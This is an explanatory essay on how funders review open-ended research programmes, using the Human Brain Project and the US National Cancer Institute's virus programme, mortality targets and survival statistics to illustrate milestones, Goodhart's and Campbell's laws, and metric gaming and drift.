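# Reviews and interim milestones for research programmes without a fixed endpoint

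## Why programmes without an endpoint are hard to review

An open-ended programme is a funded research effort whose goal has no agreed test of completion, such as conquering cancer or understanding the human brain. Governments and foundations pay for such programmes in instalments, and every year or two someone has to decide whether to continue the work, redirect it or stop. Before that decision, large funders usually hold a periodic review, a scheduled assessment by outside experts. These experts have to judge how far the work has come without knowing how much remains.

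The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is one of the oldest examples. Congress founded it in 1937, and it is now the federal government's main funder of cancer research. In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked for an extra $100 million for a campaign to find a cure for cancer, and that December he signed the National Cancer Act, which enlarged the institute's powers. The NCI's budget grew from about $230 million in 1971 to about $7 billion a year in the mid-2020s.

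The Human Brain Project had a fixed term but an equally open goal. The European Commission launched it in October 2013 as one of two research "flagships", each expected to run for about ten years and cost about €1 billion. The Commission planned to pay half and wanted national governments and private funders to pay the rest. *FET Flagships* (2014), a Commission staff paper on the scheme, gives the goal as a realistic computer model of the brain by 2023, which would help researchers understand how the brain works and what goes wrong in its diseases. By the time the project ended in 2023, it had moved much of its effort into research infrastructure (shared facilities, data and software that outside researchers can use).

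### Why "is it done?" cannot be the test

Some very large programmes do have a well-defined endpoint. The planners of the Human Genome Project aimed to sequence 95% of the gene-containing part of human DNA to an accuracy of 99.99%, and according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*, the sequencing centres had reached 99% at that accuracy by April 2003. The endpoint was partly a convention. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) described the sequence as finished although it still had nearly 400 gaps, which the technology of the day could not reliably resolve. But anyone could check whether the consortium had met its own standard.

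"Understanding the brain" has no target comparable to the 99.99%. The Human Brain Project's goal of a realistic computer model of the brain by 2023 looks more like an endpoint, since it names a product and a date, but whether it has been met depends on what "realistic" means. A model might have the right number of nerve cells, reproduce recordings from living tissue, or predict what a drug will do to a patient, and a model that passed one of these tests could fail the others. Even a model that passed them all could be about as hard for researchers to understand as the brain itself.

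The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac took part in the project's first phase and later criticised it. In *Flagship Afterthoughts*, Frégnac (2023) writes that most participants thought from the start that a simulation of a fully digitised human brain was unlikely within ten years. This is one person's account of his colleagues' beliefs, but if it is roughly right, the date of 2023 never worked as a test, even for the people who had signed up to it.

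A more basic problem is that an open-ended programme is never done. This is true whether it is going well or wasting its money, so asking if it is done gives a funder nothing to act on.

Funders are right to divide the goal into pieces that can be finished. But finishing the pieces only matters if they lead to the goal, and when nobody has solved the problem, funders can only guess whether they will. Much of the vocabulary of research reviews exists to track which pieces a team has finished and how much of that guess is still untested.

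### The terms, applied to one invented project

Suppose a health ministry wants to end age-related hearing loss, and pays a team for five years to build an atlas of the cell types in the human inner ear. The contract requires a first version by month 18. That version is a **deliverable**, a specified item (such as a report, dataset or piece of software) that a project must hand over by a set date.

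At month 24 the project reaches a **milestone**, a checkpoint with a stated test that the ministry uses to decide whether work is on course. Two outside laboratories use the atlas to sort cells from the same tissue sample, and the project passes if they agree on nine cells in ten. If they agree on only six, the ministry withholds the money for the full atlas until the team has fixed its method. A date when a report is due has no such test, so it is the date of a deliverable, even if the contract calls it a milestone.

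Every quarter the team also reports how many laboratories have downloaded the atlas, against a target of fifty. This number is a **key performance indicator** (KPI), a figure that a project regularly reports against a target as a sign of its performance.

The atlas, its software and the team's papers are **outputs**, the things the programme produces. The **outcome** is the change the ministry was paying for, which here is better hearing in old people. A project can produce many outputs without achieving any outcome. It can also hand over every deliverable on time and still fail its first milestone if the atlas is wrong.

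The KPIs used in practice are often only loosely related to a programme's goal. The European Commission's examples for its flagships included the number of doctoral students, patents, new companies, publications and trained specialists taking jobs in industry, and it planned to add indicators specific to each flagship's technical field. A brain project could do well on every one of the listed examples without anybody understanding the brain any better. The list suited the other flagship, on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), much better, because a patent is a fair sign of progress towards a graphene product but a very weak sign of progress towards a theory of the brain. According to figures Frégnac cites, the graphene project did thirteen times better than expected on patent applications per euro, and he attributes its good marks mostly to the fact that it was an industrial technology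 project from the beginning.

### Four kinds of evidence

When the ministry reviews its atlas project, it can look at four things: whether the team did the tasks it planned, what experts think of the work, whether other people use the products, and whether the world has changed.

Completed tasks are the quickest of the four to observe. The ministry can check them within months and at every reporting date, and can do so easily because the contract already lists them. They are also the least closely tied to the goal, because the connection depends entirely on the plan. If cell types turn out to have little to do with why people go deaf, a team that completed every task will have worked efficiently on the wrong thing. Teams also usually write their own plans, and a team that knows it will have to account for every task has a reason to propose tasks it is sure it can do.

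Expert opinion takes somewhat longer because the experts need some work to assess, but a panel can usually form a view within a year or two. Experts can also question the plan itself, which a checklist cannot do. The European Commission wanted its flagship reviewers to judge strategic achievements and bottlenecks, and also whether each research roadmap was still relevant as the field moved on. How closely such judgements track the goal depends on how well the experts can foresee what will matter, which they may do poorly in a field without a settled theory. They also tend to come from the same small community as the people they are judging.

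Use by outsiders appears later still. It might take two to five years for the atlas to be released and for other laboratories to learn of it, try it, and drop it if they find it useless. Such use is better evidence than opinion in one respect, because a laboratory that builds its own experiments on the atlas has committed time to it. But the laboratory may be using the atlas to study balance or train students, which does not help deaf people. Download counts are weaker evidence, because downloading the atlas doesn't commit anyone to using it.

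Change in the world is the project's goal, so measuring that change would assess the goal directly. But a treatment that began with the atlas might take fifteen years to reach patients, if it ever did, and by then the ministry would have made all its decisions about the project. Even if hearing among older people improved, quieter factories or cheaper hearing aids might be the cause, so the ministry would need to estimate what would have happened without the atlas.

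The evidence available in time for a review is therefore generally the evidence most weakly connected to the goal. Funders cannot wait for better evidence because they have to make budget decisions too often. The European Commission could not commit money to a flagship for its whole duration, so it planned to invite a new proposal about every two years and base further funding partly on the flagship's performance. Over a ten-year programme, it would have to make several decisions based on tasks, opinions and early use before anyone could know whether the work had changed medicine.

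### What happens to a measure once money depends on it

Two authors, writing independently in the 1970s, argued that imperfect evidence gets worse after a funder chooses it. The problem would be manageable if the evidence stayed only as imperfect as it was at the start.

Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, including for broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits. If the relationship held, officials could keep money growth steady with interest rates alone, and the Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971. But in 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than the estimates had predicted.

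Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the growth in the money supply to the change of regime, which set the banks competing for deposits, though critics blamed lax policy. The banks raised the interest they paid until, arguably, some borrowers could profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Each such loan added to the money supply without any increase in buying or selling. He also noticed that similar equations for money were breaking down in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

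He made a joke of this in a footnote to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists that paper as the first reference to what became **Goodhart's law**. In the usual wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". When Goodhart retold the story in 1997 he left out "tend to" and wrote that the regularity "will collapse". The softer wording seems the safer one. Even after his equation had failed, the surge in broad money came before a surge in inflation, so the number had kept some value as a warning. (The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.)

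The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about social programmes, set out **Campbell's law** in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). Under this law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes, and the likelier the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's cases shows both effects. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the figure inaccurate. They could also improve it by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to other unsolved burglaries, which distorted sentencing. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that the burglars had not committed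 many of the burglaries they confessed to in this way.

For a research funder, a misleading KPI does more harm by distorting the research than by misleading the review panel. It can mislead a panel for a year, but the next panel may notice the problem. Scientists cannot recover the year they spent on whatever raises the KPI.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one anecdote comes close to a natural comparison. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census figures and suspected the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently almost nobody had used the census to decide anything. If that explanation is correct, a measure's good record from before it affected anyone's budget is poor evidence that it will be reliable afterwards.

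Replacing one indicator with another may not help much. A Soviet nail factory did best by making its largest nails when planners judged output by weight, and its smallest when they judged it by the number of items. Many writers, including Campbell, hoped that several imperfect indicators together would be harder to corrupt than one. Campbell also noted that V. F. Ridgway, who had studied performance measures in the 1950s, doubted this.

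### Gaming and drift

A measure and a goal can come apart in two ways, and a reviewer has to look for them differently.

**Gaming** means raising a measure in ways that do not advance the goal it stands for. Schools in the US city of Texarkana hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid the contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions that would be on the final test. Almost everyone else thought this was a scandal, but Campbell reports that the contractors defended it by saying the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

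**Drift** is the gradual replacement of the original goal by what is measured or achievable, and it can happen without anyone cheating. One of Campbell's examples began as an honest reform. Early in the Vietnam War, official estimates of enemy casualties were implausibly large, so the American military introduced a more cautious figure, the "body count", which included only the dead the enemy had left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to rate battalions by their body counts, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself, alongside or in place of older goals such as holding territory.

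Some cases fall between gaming and drift. When managers at an employment office rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place. Every placement was real, and one could call this gaming or drift depending on whether the staff realised they were doing it.

An outside evaluator caught the Texarkana contractors because they had done something wrong, but a project can drift while reporting honestly. If the inner-ear team spends its fourth year adding mouse tissue to the atlas because many laboratories have asked for it, each report will be accurate and the download figures will look good. A reviewer will notice that deafness has dropped out of the project only by checking the ministry's original request. That takes continuity, which the Human Brain Project lacked, according to Frégnac: the project revised many of its objectives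 along the way, the Commission often replaced the reviewers between phases, and nobody could follow the whole project against a common set of criteria.

A programme can also revise its objectives for good reasons. The European Commission wanted each flagship's roadmap to be a "living document", open to new ideas from inside and outside the project, and it would be worrying if a programme learned nothing in ten years that changed its plans. If the inner-ear team dropped cell types because its own experiments had shown that hearing fails somewhere else, the ministry should be pleased. To tell such a change from drift, a reviewer would need to see the reasons the team gave at the time, as well as the old and new objectives.

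## Milestone plans and numerical goals at the National Cancer Institute, 1964 to 2015

One way to tell a justified change of course from drift is to write down, before work starts, which finding would justify each next step. Three NCI staff members tried this in 1964 for a search for viruses that cause human leukaemia. In the 1980s the institute instead set a target for the national cancer death rate, and in 2003 its director promised an end to death from cancer by 2015.

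### A chart for finding a cancer virus

Few cancer researchers took an interest in viruses until 1953, when Ludwik Gross showed that a virus could cause leukaemia in mice. Others soon found more such viruses in animals, and the NCI began to hope for a vaccine against human leukaemia. In July 1964 the NCI's director, Kenneth Endicott, asked Congress for an extra $10 million. Part of his case was that electron microscopes had shown particles resembling mouse leukaemia virus in the blood of 8 of just over 50 children with leukaemia, and in none of 86 healthy people.

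Congress provided the money, and Endicott told two of his staff, Carl Baker and Lou Carrese, to plan a programme. Baker writes in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* that they and the virologist Frank Rauscher shut themselves away for three weeks that September. Baker later became the institute's director, so his history is an insider's defence of the programme as well as a record of it.

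The planners started from the network charts that engineers had used for the Polaris missile and large construction projects. These charts show which tasks depend on others and require an estimate of how long each task will take. Nobody could estimate how long it would take to find an unknown virus, so Carrese and Baker (1967), in *The Convergence Technique*, kept the ordering but gave up the tight schedule. They sequenced projects by "research logic", placing each project after those whose results it needed, and drew up a matrix relating the work to the staff, materials, equipment and money it required.

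The leukaemia plan began with the assumption that at least one virus was necessary to cause at least one kind of human leukaemia, and that it stayed in the patient's body. The main objective was a vaccine or some other means of control, to be reached in four phases. In the first, researchers would find a candidate virus and grow it in the laboratory. In the second, they would produce it in large quantities along with antibodies against it. In the third, they would establish that it caused leukaemia in people and develop a vaccine, and in the fourth they would run field trials. A parallel line of work covered the production and quality control of viruses and vaccines.

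The chart also had "decision points", where managers had to decide whether to move the work along. For each one, the planners listed the criteria and the information needed to apply them. When the NCI later charted its drug research in the same way, it added "monitoring points", where managers would periodically decide whether the programme's structure had to change. Decision points are milestones in the sense used here, while monitoring points guard against a team passing its milestones on a plan that no longer makes sense.

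An earlier NCI task force had reasoned similarly. In February 1963 its chairman, Ray Bryan, reported that until someone had detected and grown a human leukaemia virus, there was no basis for trying to prove that it caused the disease. He added that if a substantial effort failed "after a few years", the institute should reconsider its reliance on methods that had worked in mice and chickens, although the failure would not prove that no virus was involved. This was close to a stopping rule, but Bryan did not specify how much effort or how many years.

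The assumption at the top of the chart was the plan's weak point. In the same month as Endicott's request, the NCI's chief of epidemiology, Robert Miller, published a paper pointing out that studies of patients had found no convincing sign of leukaemia spreading as a virus would. Baker concedes that the programme paid this too little attention. The four phase headings describe only what to do after a success, and a team that keeps failing to find a virus stays in phase one. Frank Horsfall of the Sloan-Kettering Institute had raised a more general doubt at the task force's first meeting in 1962, when he said it might be a mistake to suggest there was any satisfactory systematic way to discover the unknown.

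### What the Zinder committee found

The NCI ran the programme mainly through contracts, which buy work the institute has decided it wants, rather than research grants, which support a scientist's own idea after outside scientists have judged it. Eight working groups, with 59 members from inside and outside the NCI, planned the projects and reviewed the proposals. By the end of June 1965, every planned project had a signed contract. The programme soon widened from leukaemia to cancer in general and became known as the Special Virus Cancer Program.

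By 1973 outside scientists and some of the NCI's own staff were complaining about it, and the National Cancer Advisory Board asked a nine-member committee under the molecular biologist Norton Zinder to investigate. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, from March 1974, has the main findings. In one year the programme had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, while the NCI's virology grants outside it came to $7 million for 100 grants. That is about $320,000 per contract and $70,000 per grant. (The newsletter puts these sums in fiscal 1972. The NCI division in charge, in a reply republished on the Cancer History Project website, puts the contracts in fiscal 1973.)

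Most of the committee's complaints were about who decided on the contracts. Members of the working groups generally held generous contracts, and new members tended to get them too. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Renewal had become almost automatic, which the committee thought partly explained the poor quality of some of the research.

The committee also said that the programme's direct targets had "become fuzzy since 1964" while its funds kept growing, and that it now seemed to exist for its own sake. The decision points should have prevented this, but they depended on somebody being willing to apply the criteria, and the people best placed to say that a line of work had failed were often being paid to continue it.

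The committee wanted the NCI to end every current contract over three years and open the money to competition. Scientists from outside the institute would form the majority of each new working group, and most of them, at first, would also come from outside the programme. The committee still wanted the search for cancer viruses to continue. It considered the level of spending appropriate and thought viruses probably caused some human cancers, and it said most scientists agreed. The expert reviewers identified the conflicts of interest but largely shared the programme's view of the science.

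### What the virus programme produced

The programme never delivered a leukaemia vaccine, but its defenders point to the research materials it supplied. It mass-produced standard viruses, antibodies, cell lines and animals when researchers could not buy them, and it checked their quality. These checks were needed, as one in four of the 102 cell cultures and virus stocks from 16 laboratories in an early NCI test was contaminated. The programme also distributed large amounts of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, which became a basic tool for studying retroviruses and cloning genes.

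Researchers in the programme also found mutants of a chicken tumour virus that made cells cancerous at 34°C but not at 41°C, which suggested that a single gene, *src*, caused the change. Two other researchers in the programme, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, proposed that cells carry "oncogenes", which can cause cancer when something switches them on. Huebner thought that some of these had come from viruses. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus later showed that such genes are a normal part of animal chromosomes, which led researchers to study the cell's own genes instead of searching for infections.

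Baker also credits the programme with the concepts and tools that let researchers identify the AIDS virus quickly, and he quotes Anthony Fauci, then head of the US institute for infectious diseases, making a similar point. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, complained in 1982 of an "unfair public misconception" that the programme had failed. The historian Robin Scheffler told The Cancer Letter, in remarks on the Cancer History Project website, that if the programme was a moonshot, it was "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there".

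How much credit the programme deserves depends on what the same scientists would have done with ordinary grants, which we can't know. The strongest case for the programme rests on its reagents and testing services, because its critics also accepted their value. Zinder's committee wanted the NCI to keep supplying them and to offer them to scientists outside the programme. The claim about oncogenes is harder to judge, since the discovery took many people and a good deal of luck.

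A reviewer in 1972 could hardly have seen any of this in the programme's formal record. The planners had listed reagents as a means of reaching the vaccine, and none of the phases allowed for the discovery that cancer genes belong to the cell. Publications were easy to count, and Baker's total for that year is 604, of which 310 were still in press, but the total would have been much the same if oncogenes had proved unimportant. The original assumption did turn out to be true in a narrow way. In 1980 Robert Gallo's laboratory at the NCI reported a retrovirus that researchers then tied to a rare leukaemia of adults, though not to the childhood leukaemias that had prompted the programme.

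### Halving the death rate by 2000

A target for the death rate avoids having to choose the right intermediate steps, since it measures the result the public is paying for. In 1985 the National Cancer Advisory Board approved a staff report that set the goal of halving cancer mortality by 2000. Peter Greenwald and Edward Sondik of the NCI edited the final version, *Cancer Control Objectives for the Nation*, in 1986. The measure was the age-adjusted mortality rate, which holds the age mix of the population constant so that ageing alone does not raise the rate.

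In the draft, which The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report* excerpted in July 1985, the institute aimed to halve the rate it projected for 2000. A year later the NCI's director gave the goal as half the 1980 rate (DeVita, in *The Next Fifteen Years*). The draft predicted that lung cancer would keep pushing the rate up, so its target was easier to meet. If the projection stood 10% above the 1980 level, for example, halving it would mean a fall of only 45% from 1980.

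The National Cancer Institute based the goal on a computer model. According to one of its project records, staff wrote a large program that projected cancer cases and deaths from 1980 to 2020, drawing partly on earlier work by David Eddy of Duke University. The modellers could change inputs such as the number of smokers or patient survival and see how far the projected death rate fell. The project also aimed to adapt the institute's objectives to fit the model.

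The table below sets the draft's targets beside DeVita's estimates of what each change would take off the death rate.

| Change | Starting point | Target for 2000 | Expected cut in the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less smoking | 33.8% of adults (1983) | 15% or less | 15%, if smoking halved by 1990 |
| Breast screening | 15% of women aged 40 to 70 had a yearly mammogram | 80% | 3%, together with cervical screening |
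| Cervical screening | 57% of women aged 40 to 70 had a smear test every three years | 85% | (included above) |
| Less fat in the diet | 160 grams a day | 100 grams a day | no figure |
| Best existing treatment for everyone | not stated | full and rapid use | 10 to 15% |
| New treatments | not stated | advances already in sight | 10% |

The figures add up to between 38% and 43%, so diet would have had to supply most of the rest. There was little evidence that it could. The draft cited an estimate that diet accounted for about 35% of cancer deaths, but the range was 10% to 70%, and trials of whether changing people's diets would prevent cancer were still under way.

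The screening figure looks reasonable. A trial in New York had found that screening women over 50 cut their deaths from breast cancer by 30%. Raising the share of women screened from 15% to 80% would therefore prevent at most a fifth of breast cancer deaths. Breast cancer caused 18% of cancer deaths among women, so this would prevent between 1% and 2% of all cancer deaths, and cervical screening would prevent some more.

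The smoking figure seems generous. Smoking caused about 30% of cancer deaths, so the 15% figure seems to assume that halving smoking would halve those deaths within a decade. But the draft put the fall in risk at "at least half" within ten years of quitting. If the risk fell by only half, and half of all smokers quit by 1990, the death rate in 2000 would be closer to 7.5% lower. It was also ambitious to expect in 1986 that smoking would halve by 1990.

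Half of the whole reduction had to come from treatment. The draft's authors assumed that survival would improve by 1.5% each year over the year before. Compounded over 15 years, that would lift the share of patients alive after five years from 49% to about 61%. By the draft's own figures, survival had risen faster than that between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, from 38% to 48%. But it had then gained only about one percentage point by the 1976 to 1981 diagnoses, or roughly half a per cent a year. The planners were counting on a return to the earlier pace. (Whether survival rates measure progress in treatment at all was already in dispute.)

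The goal assumed "full and rapid" use of the best treatments. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) checked whether patients were receiving them for seven cancers. In 1985, according to GAO's *Cancer Treatment* (1988), 37% of eligible patients with breast cancer, 25% of those with small-cell lung cancer and 20% of those with Hodgkin's disease did not receive the treatment that the NCI considered best. The institute had a database to tell doctors about the best treatments, but only about 575 people nationwide used it in an average month through the National Library of Medicine, the main route to it. Many NCI staff told the auditors that getting treatments into practice was not the institute's job and should not be.

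David Korn, chairman of the advisory board, had worried that the institute would spend more and more on mass population studies as 2000 approached, "chasing elusive goals" when much of the effort lay outside its control. Richard Bloch, another member, feared that people would see the NCI spending the money while deaths went on rising. Helene Brown replied that somebody had to set objectives. She said that the smear test dated from 1938, but that nobody had told the public about it until the American Cancer Society did in 1955. The board approved the report unanimously, and some members asked for projected death rates for every year from 1985 to 2000. With those projections, the institute could have detected a shortfall long before the deadline.

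The cancer death rate rose to a peak in 1991 and then fell by less than 1% a year through the 1990s, according to *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* in Issues in Science and Technology. Federal statisticians, adjusting to the age mix of the 2000 population, put the rate at 207.9 deaths per 100,000 people in 1980 and 199.6 in 2000, a fall of 4%. The easier version of the goal, half the rate projected for 2000, was also missed. Even if the projected rate had been 20% above the 1980 level, the target would have been about 125.

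DeVita had predicted that recent advances in treatment would start to show in the mortality figures early in the 1990s. The rate did start to fall at about that time, but the cause may have been different. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar, 1997) attributed the important declines to less smoking and better screening, and called the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing".

The goal clearly failed, but the reasons are harder to establish. Smoking fell much less than planned, to about 23% of adults in 2000 according to the federal health survey. The NCI had also made the goal conditional on funding. The Cancer Letter reported that the institute would need about $2 billion a year by 1990, and it received about $1.6 billion. An institute that misses a conditional target can blame the unmet condition, and nobody can show that another $400 million would not have helped. But the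 missing money could hardly account for the gap between 4% and 50%.

The goal may still have influenced what the NCI did. Smoking control was the "cornerstone" of the plan, and the NCI raised its spending on smoking and tobacco research from $21 million in 1985 to $47 million in 1991. However, this spending had already nearly doubled in the three years before 1985, so some of the increase would probably have happened without the goal. The federal government's next target, set by the Department of Health and Human Services, was more modest, a 21% fall by 2010 from the 1999 rate of 200.8.

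### An end to death from cancer by 2015

Andrew von Eschenbach, a cancer surgeon who had survived the disease, became the NCI's director in 2002. In February 2003 he announced that the institute's goal was to eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015.

He argued that a tumour develops over many years in many steps, from the first genetic damage to its spread around the body, and that doctors could intervene at any of them. They might prevent some cancers, catch others early, and hold the rest in check as chronic diseases that patients could live with, though he did not promise to eliminate cancer. He thought knowledge of cancer genes was growing fast enough to make this approach possible, provided the NCI put as much effort into developing and delivering treatments as into discovery.

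Many cancer researchers thought the 2015 date impossible and worried that it would raise false hopes. Drug development times gave them good reason to doubt it. A new cancer drug commonly takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to general use, so most of the drugs that could affect deaths in 2015 would already have been in development in 2003, and none of them looked likely to stop people dying of advanced lung or pancreatic cancer. Some ambitious goals are meant to change how people work rather than to forecast results, and the 2015 goal could be defended as one of these. But a funder cannot use such a goal to decide whether a programme is on course, because everyone expects the programme to fall far short of it.

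Outsiders could at least check the calculation that came with the 1985 goal, and the advisory board had asked for yearly figures to go with it. "Suffering" has no agreed measure, and reviewers in 2006 or 2010 could not use the 2015 target of zero deaths to judge whether a year had gone well.

The institute put the goal in the title of its strategic plan in January 2006. By then von Eschenbach was also acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, and he left the NCI later that year. His successor, John Niederhuber, gave the 2015 deadline much less prominence, and it dropped out of use well before that year, when about 596,000 Americans died of cancer.

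### Annual targets for research agencies

Congress wanted evidence more often than every 15 years. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required each federal agency to write a strategic plan, set annual performance goals and report its results against them. The first annual plans covered fiscal 1999, and the first reports were due in March 2000. The goals were supposed to be objective, quantifiable and measurable, but an agency that could not express a goal that way could ask the White House budget office for permission to describe in words a minimally effective programme and a successful one.

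That exception mattered a great deal to agencies that paid for basic research. An agency that processes benefit claims can promise to handle them five days faster next year and then check whether it did, but a laboratory cannot sensibly promise a discovery by September. It will tend to promise papers or safe experiments instead.

*Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999), a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that agencies evaluate applied and basic research differently. Applied research has a defined practical aim, so an agency can measure its progress every year against milestones. The practical benefits of basic research are unpredictable and often arrive decades later, so the committee thought that measuring them annually would be useless, or harmful if it steered scientists towards quick results.

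The committee still proposed that experts review basic research, by judging its current quality, relevance and leadership. For quality, reviewers would compare the work with other work in the field. For relevance, they would ask whether it bears on the agency's mission, and the panel would include people who might use the results. For leadership, scientists from several countries would judge whether the work was at the forefront of the field worldwide. The committee also wanted agencies to check that they were training enough scientists, since trained scientists are a benefit of basic research whatever the experiments show.

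The virus cancer programme is a useful test of this because it mixed the two kinds of research. Its managers ran the search for an unknown virus as applied work with phases to complete, although nobody knew whether the virus existed. Reviewers judging quality would have rated parts of the programme poorly, as Zinder's committee did, but they might have rated the work on tumour virus genes highly long before anyone could say what it was for.

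A weakness of the National Academies' method is that its results depend entirely on the panel. Experts reviewed the programme extensively before 1973, but those experts held its contracts. Independent reviewers would have avoided the conflicts of interest, but they would probably still have shared the belief in a viral cause. Judgements of relevance are especially vulnerable to shared beliefs, because a panel that accepts a programme's central assumption will find most of its projects relevant.

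### What a grantee reports now

Scientists with a multi-year NCI grant now file a Research Performance Progress Report before each new year of funding. They restate the project's aims, describe their progress, and set out their plans for the coming year. They list papers, data, software and inventions, name the people who worked on the project, and explain any delays or changes of approach. If the research involves patients, they report how many have enrolled.

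An NCI programme officer reads the report and decides whether progress is good enough to release the next year's money. Outside scientists usually judge the project only when the grantee applies for a renewal, typically after about five years.

This seems sensible for supervising one project. The officer can see that a trial has recruited only a third of its patients, or that a key member of staff has left, and can act within the year. The scientist writes the report, but outside reviewers will compare it with the published work at renewal, which gives some protection against exaggeration.

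The NCI learns much less from the reports about the programme as a whole, and combining them adds little. Each grantee reports only on the aims in one application, so nobody is asked whether five other laboratories are doing the same experiment or whether an important question is not being studied at all. If most grantees in a field share a mistaken assumption, each can still report good progress within it, as the virus hunters could. The reports also come too early, because a grant ends long before anyone knows whether its papers changed treatment.

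Carrese and Baker's chart was meant to address the first of these problems. It showed how each project was supposed to feed the next, so a manager could at least see which projects would have nothing to work on if an earlier one failed. A progress report doesn't show these links. An NCI official who wants to know whether the institute's several thousand grants add up to progress against cancer has to look elsewhere, usually at the national figures for survival and deaths.

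## Survival and mortality rates as measures of progress against cancer, 1985 to 2026

In the mid-1980s, national statistics gave conflicting evidence about whether the United States was making progress against cancer. The survival rate, which is the share of patients still alive a set time after diagnosis, usually five years, had been rising for decades, which suggested progress. But the mortality rate, the number of cancer deaths a year per 100,000 people in the whole population, had been rising too. In public, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) tended to cite survival, and statisticians have argued ever since about whether it should have.

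### How the NCI computes the two rates

The cancer mortality rate is calculated from death certificates, which the states send to the National Center for Health Statistics. The crude rate is a year's cancer deaths divided by the population. To adjust it for ageing, statisticians calculate a rate for each age group and average them, weighting each by that group's share of the population in a fixed year.

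The choice of population year can affect the measured change in mortality. In 1997 John Bailar, a statistician, and Heather Gornik used the 1990 population and found that the cancer death rate had fallen by 1.0% between 1991 and 1994. The National Cancer Institute (1997) replied that it had calculated a fall of 2.6% over roughly the same period. The figures probably differed partly because the institute used the 1970 population. That population was younger, and death rates had been falling among younger people while rising among older ones, so using it made the improvement look larger.

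Survival rates take more work to compile than mortality rates, because someone has to follow the patients. Since 1973 the US National Cancer Institute has paid regional registries to record every cancer diagnosed in their areas, through its Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results (SEER) programme. In the mid-1980s SEER had 11 registries covering about 12% of the population. Staff traced patients through death certificates, hospital readmissions and letters to doctors, and in Puerto Rico they went from house to house.

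GAO's *Cancer Patient Survival* (1987) calculates a five-year survival rate for 1,000 invented patients, diagnosed between 1976 and 1981 and followed to the end of 1981. In the first year after diagnosis, 420 of them die. The registry loses contact with another 25, and for 90 more the study ends before their year is up. The method counts each of those 115 people as half a patient, which leaves 942.5 at risk. Dividing 420 by 942.5 gives a 45% chance of dying, so 55% survive the first year. The same calculation gives a survival rate of 84% for the second year, 96% for the third and fourth, and 100% for the fifth. Multiplying the five rates together gives a five-year survival rate of 43%, even though most of the patients were diagnosed less than five years before the study ended.

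Some of these patients will have died of heart attacks or in road accidents. The NCI therefore divides the result by the survival it would expect among people of the same age, sex and race in the general population, and calls this the relative survival rate. The correction can be large. Among bladder cancer patients in their mid-seventies and older, 32% were alive after five years, but the relative rate was 58%, because only about 55% of similar people in the general population would have lived another five years. This method avoids having to decide what each patient died of, but most people would misread a relative rate of 50% as meaning that half the patients are alive.

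### How survival became the public sign of progress

At the hearings on the 1985 budget, the NCI's director cited rising survival as evidence that the country was bringing cancer under control. Survival was an understandable choice because patients ask their doctors about it and because GAO found it was the only one of the three main national measures that had improved since 1950. The other two were mortality and incidence, which counts new cases.

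The National Cancer Institute (NCI) set a short-term goal of 50% relative survival after five years, and officials told Congress that the country was about to reach it. Bailar and Smith (1986) pointed out in *Progress Against Cancer?* that news stories did not always explain that the figure left out nonwhite patients and used relative rates. For white patients diagnosed in 1978, five-year relative survival was 49.2%, while 40.1% were alive after five years. Bailar and Smith also noted that the NCI used mortality for its goal of halving the cancer burden by 2000 but still used survival to describe its past progress.

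### How survival can rise without anyone living longer

Survival is measured from diagnosis, so a survival rate can change either because patients die later or because doctors have changed when they diagnose cancer or what they count as cancer.

Suppose a woman has a cancer that will kill her at 70 whatever her doctors do. If they find it when she is 67, she lives for three more years and counts as a death in the five-year figures. If a new scan finds it when she is 64, she still dies at 70 but counts as a survivor, because she lives for six years after the diagnosis. Statisticians call this lead-time bias. If every patient were like her, the scan would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without changing the mortality rate.

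Finding a cancer early can also save a life, since a surgeon may be able to remove a tumour before it spreads. But survival rates rise whether early detection prevents deaths or only makes the diagnosis earlier, so the rate alone can't show which has happened. Downey (2025), in *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading*, describes a video about full-body scans in which Nassim Taleb and Emi Gal look at a table of survival by stage, a measure of how far the cancer has spread. Survival is highest for tumours that have not spread, and they wrongly take this as evidence that screening is worthwhile. The table could look much the same if screening only led to earlier diagnosis and didn't help anyone live longer.

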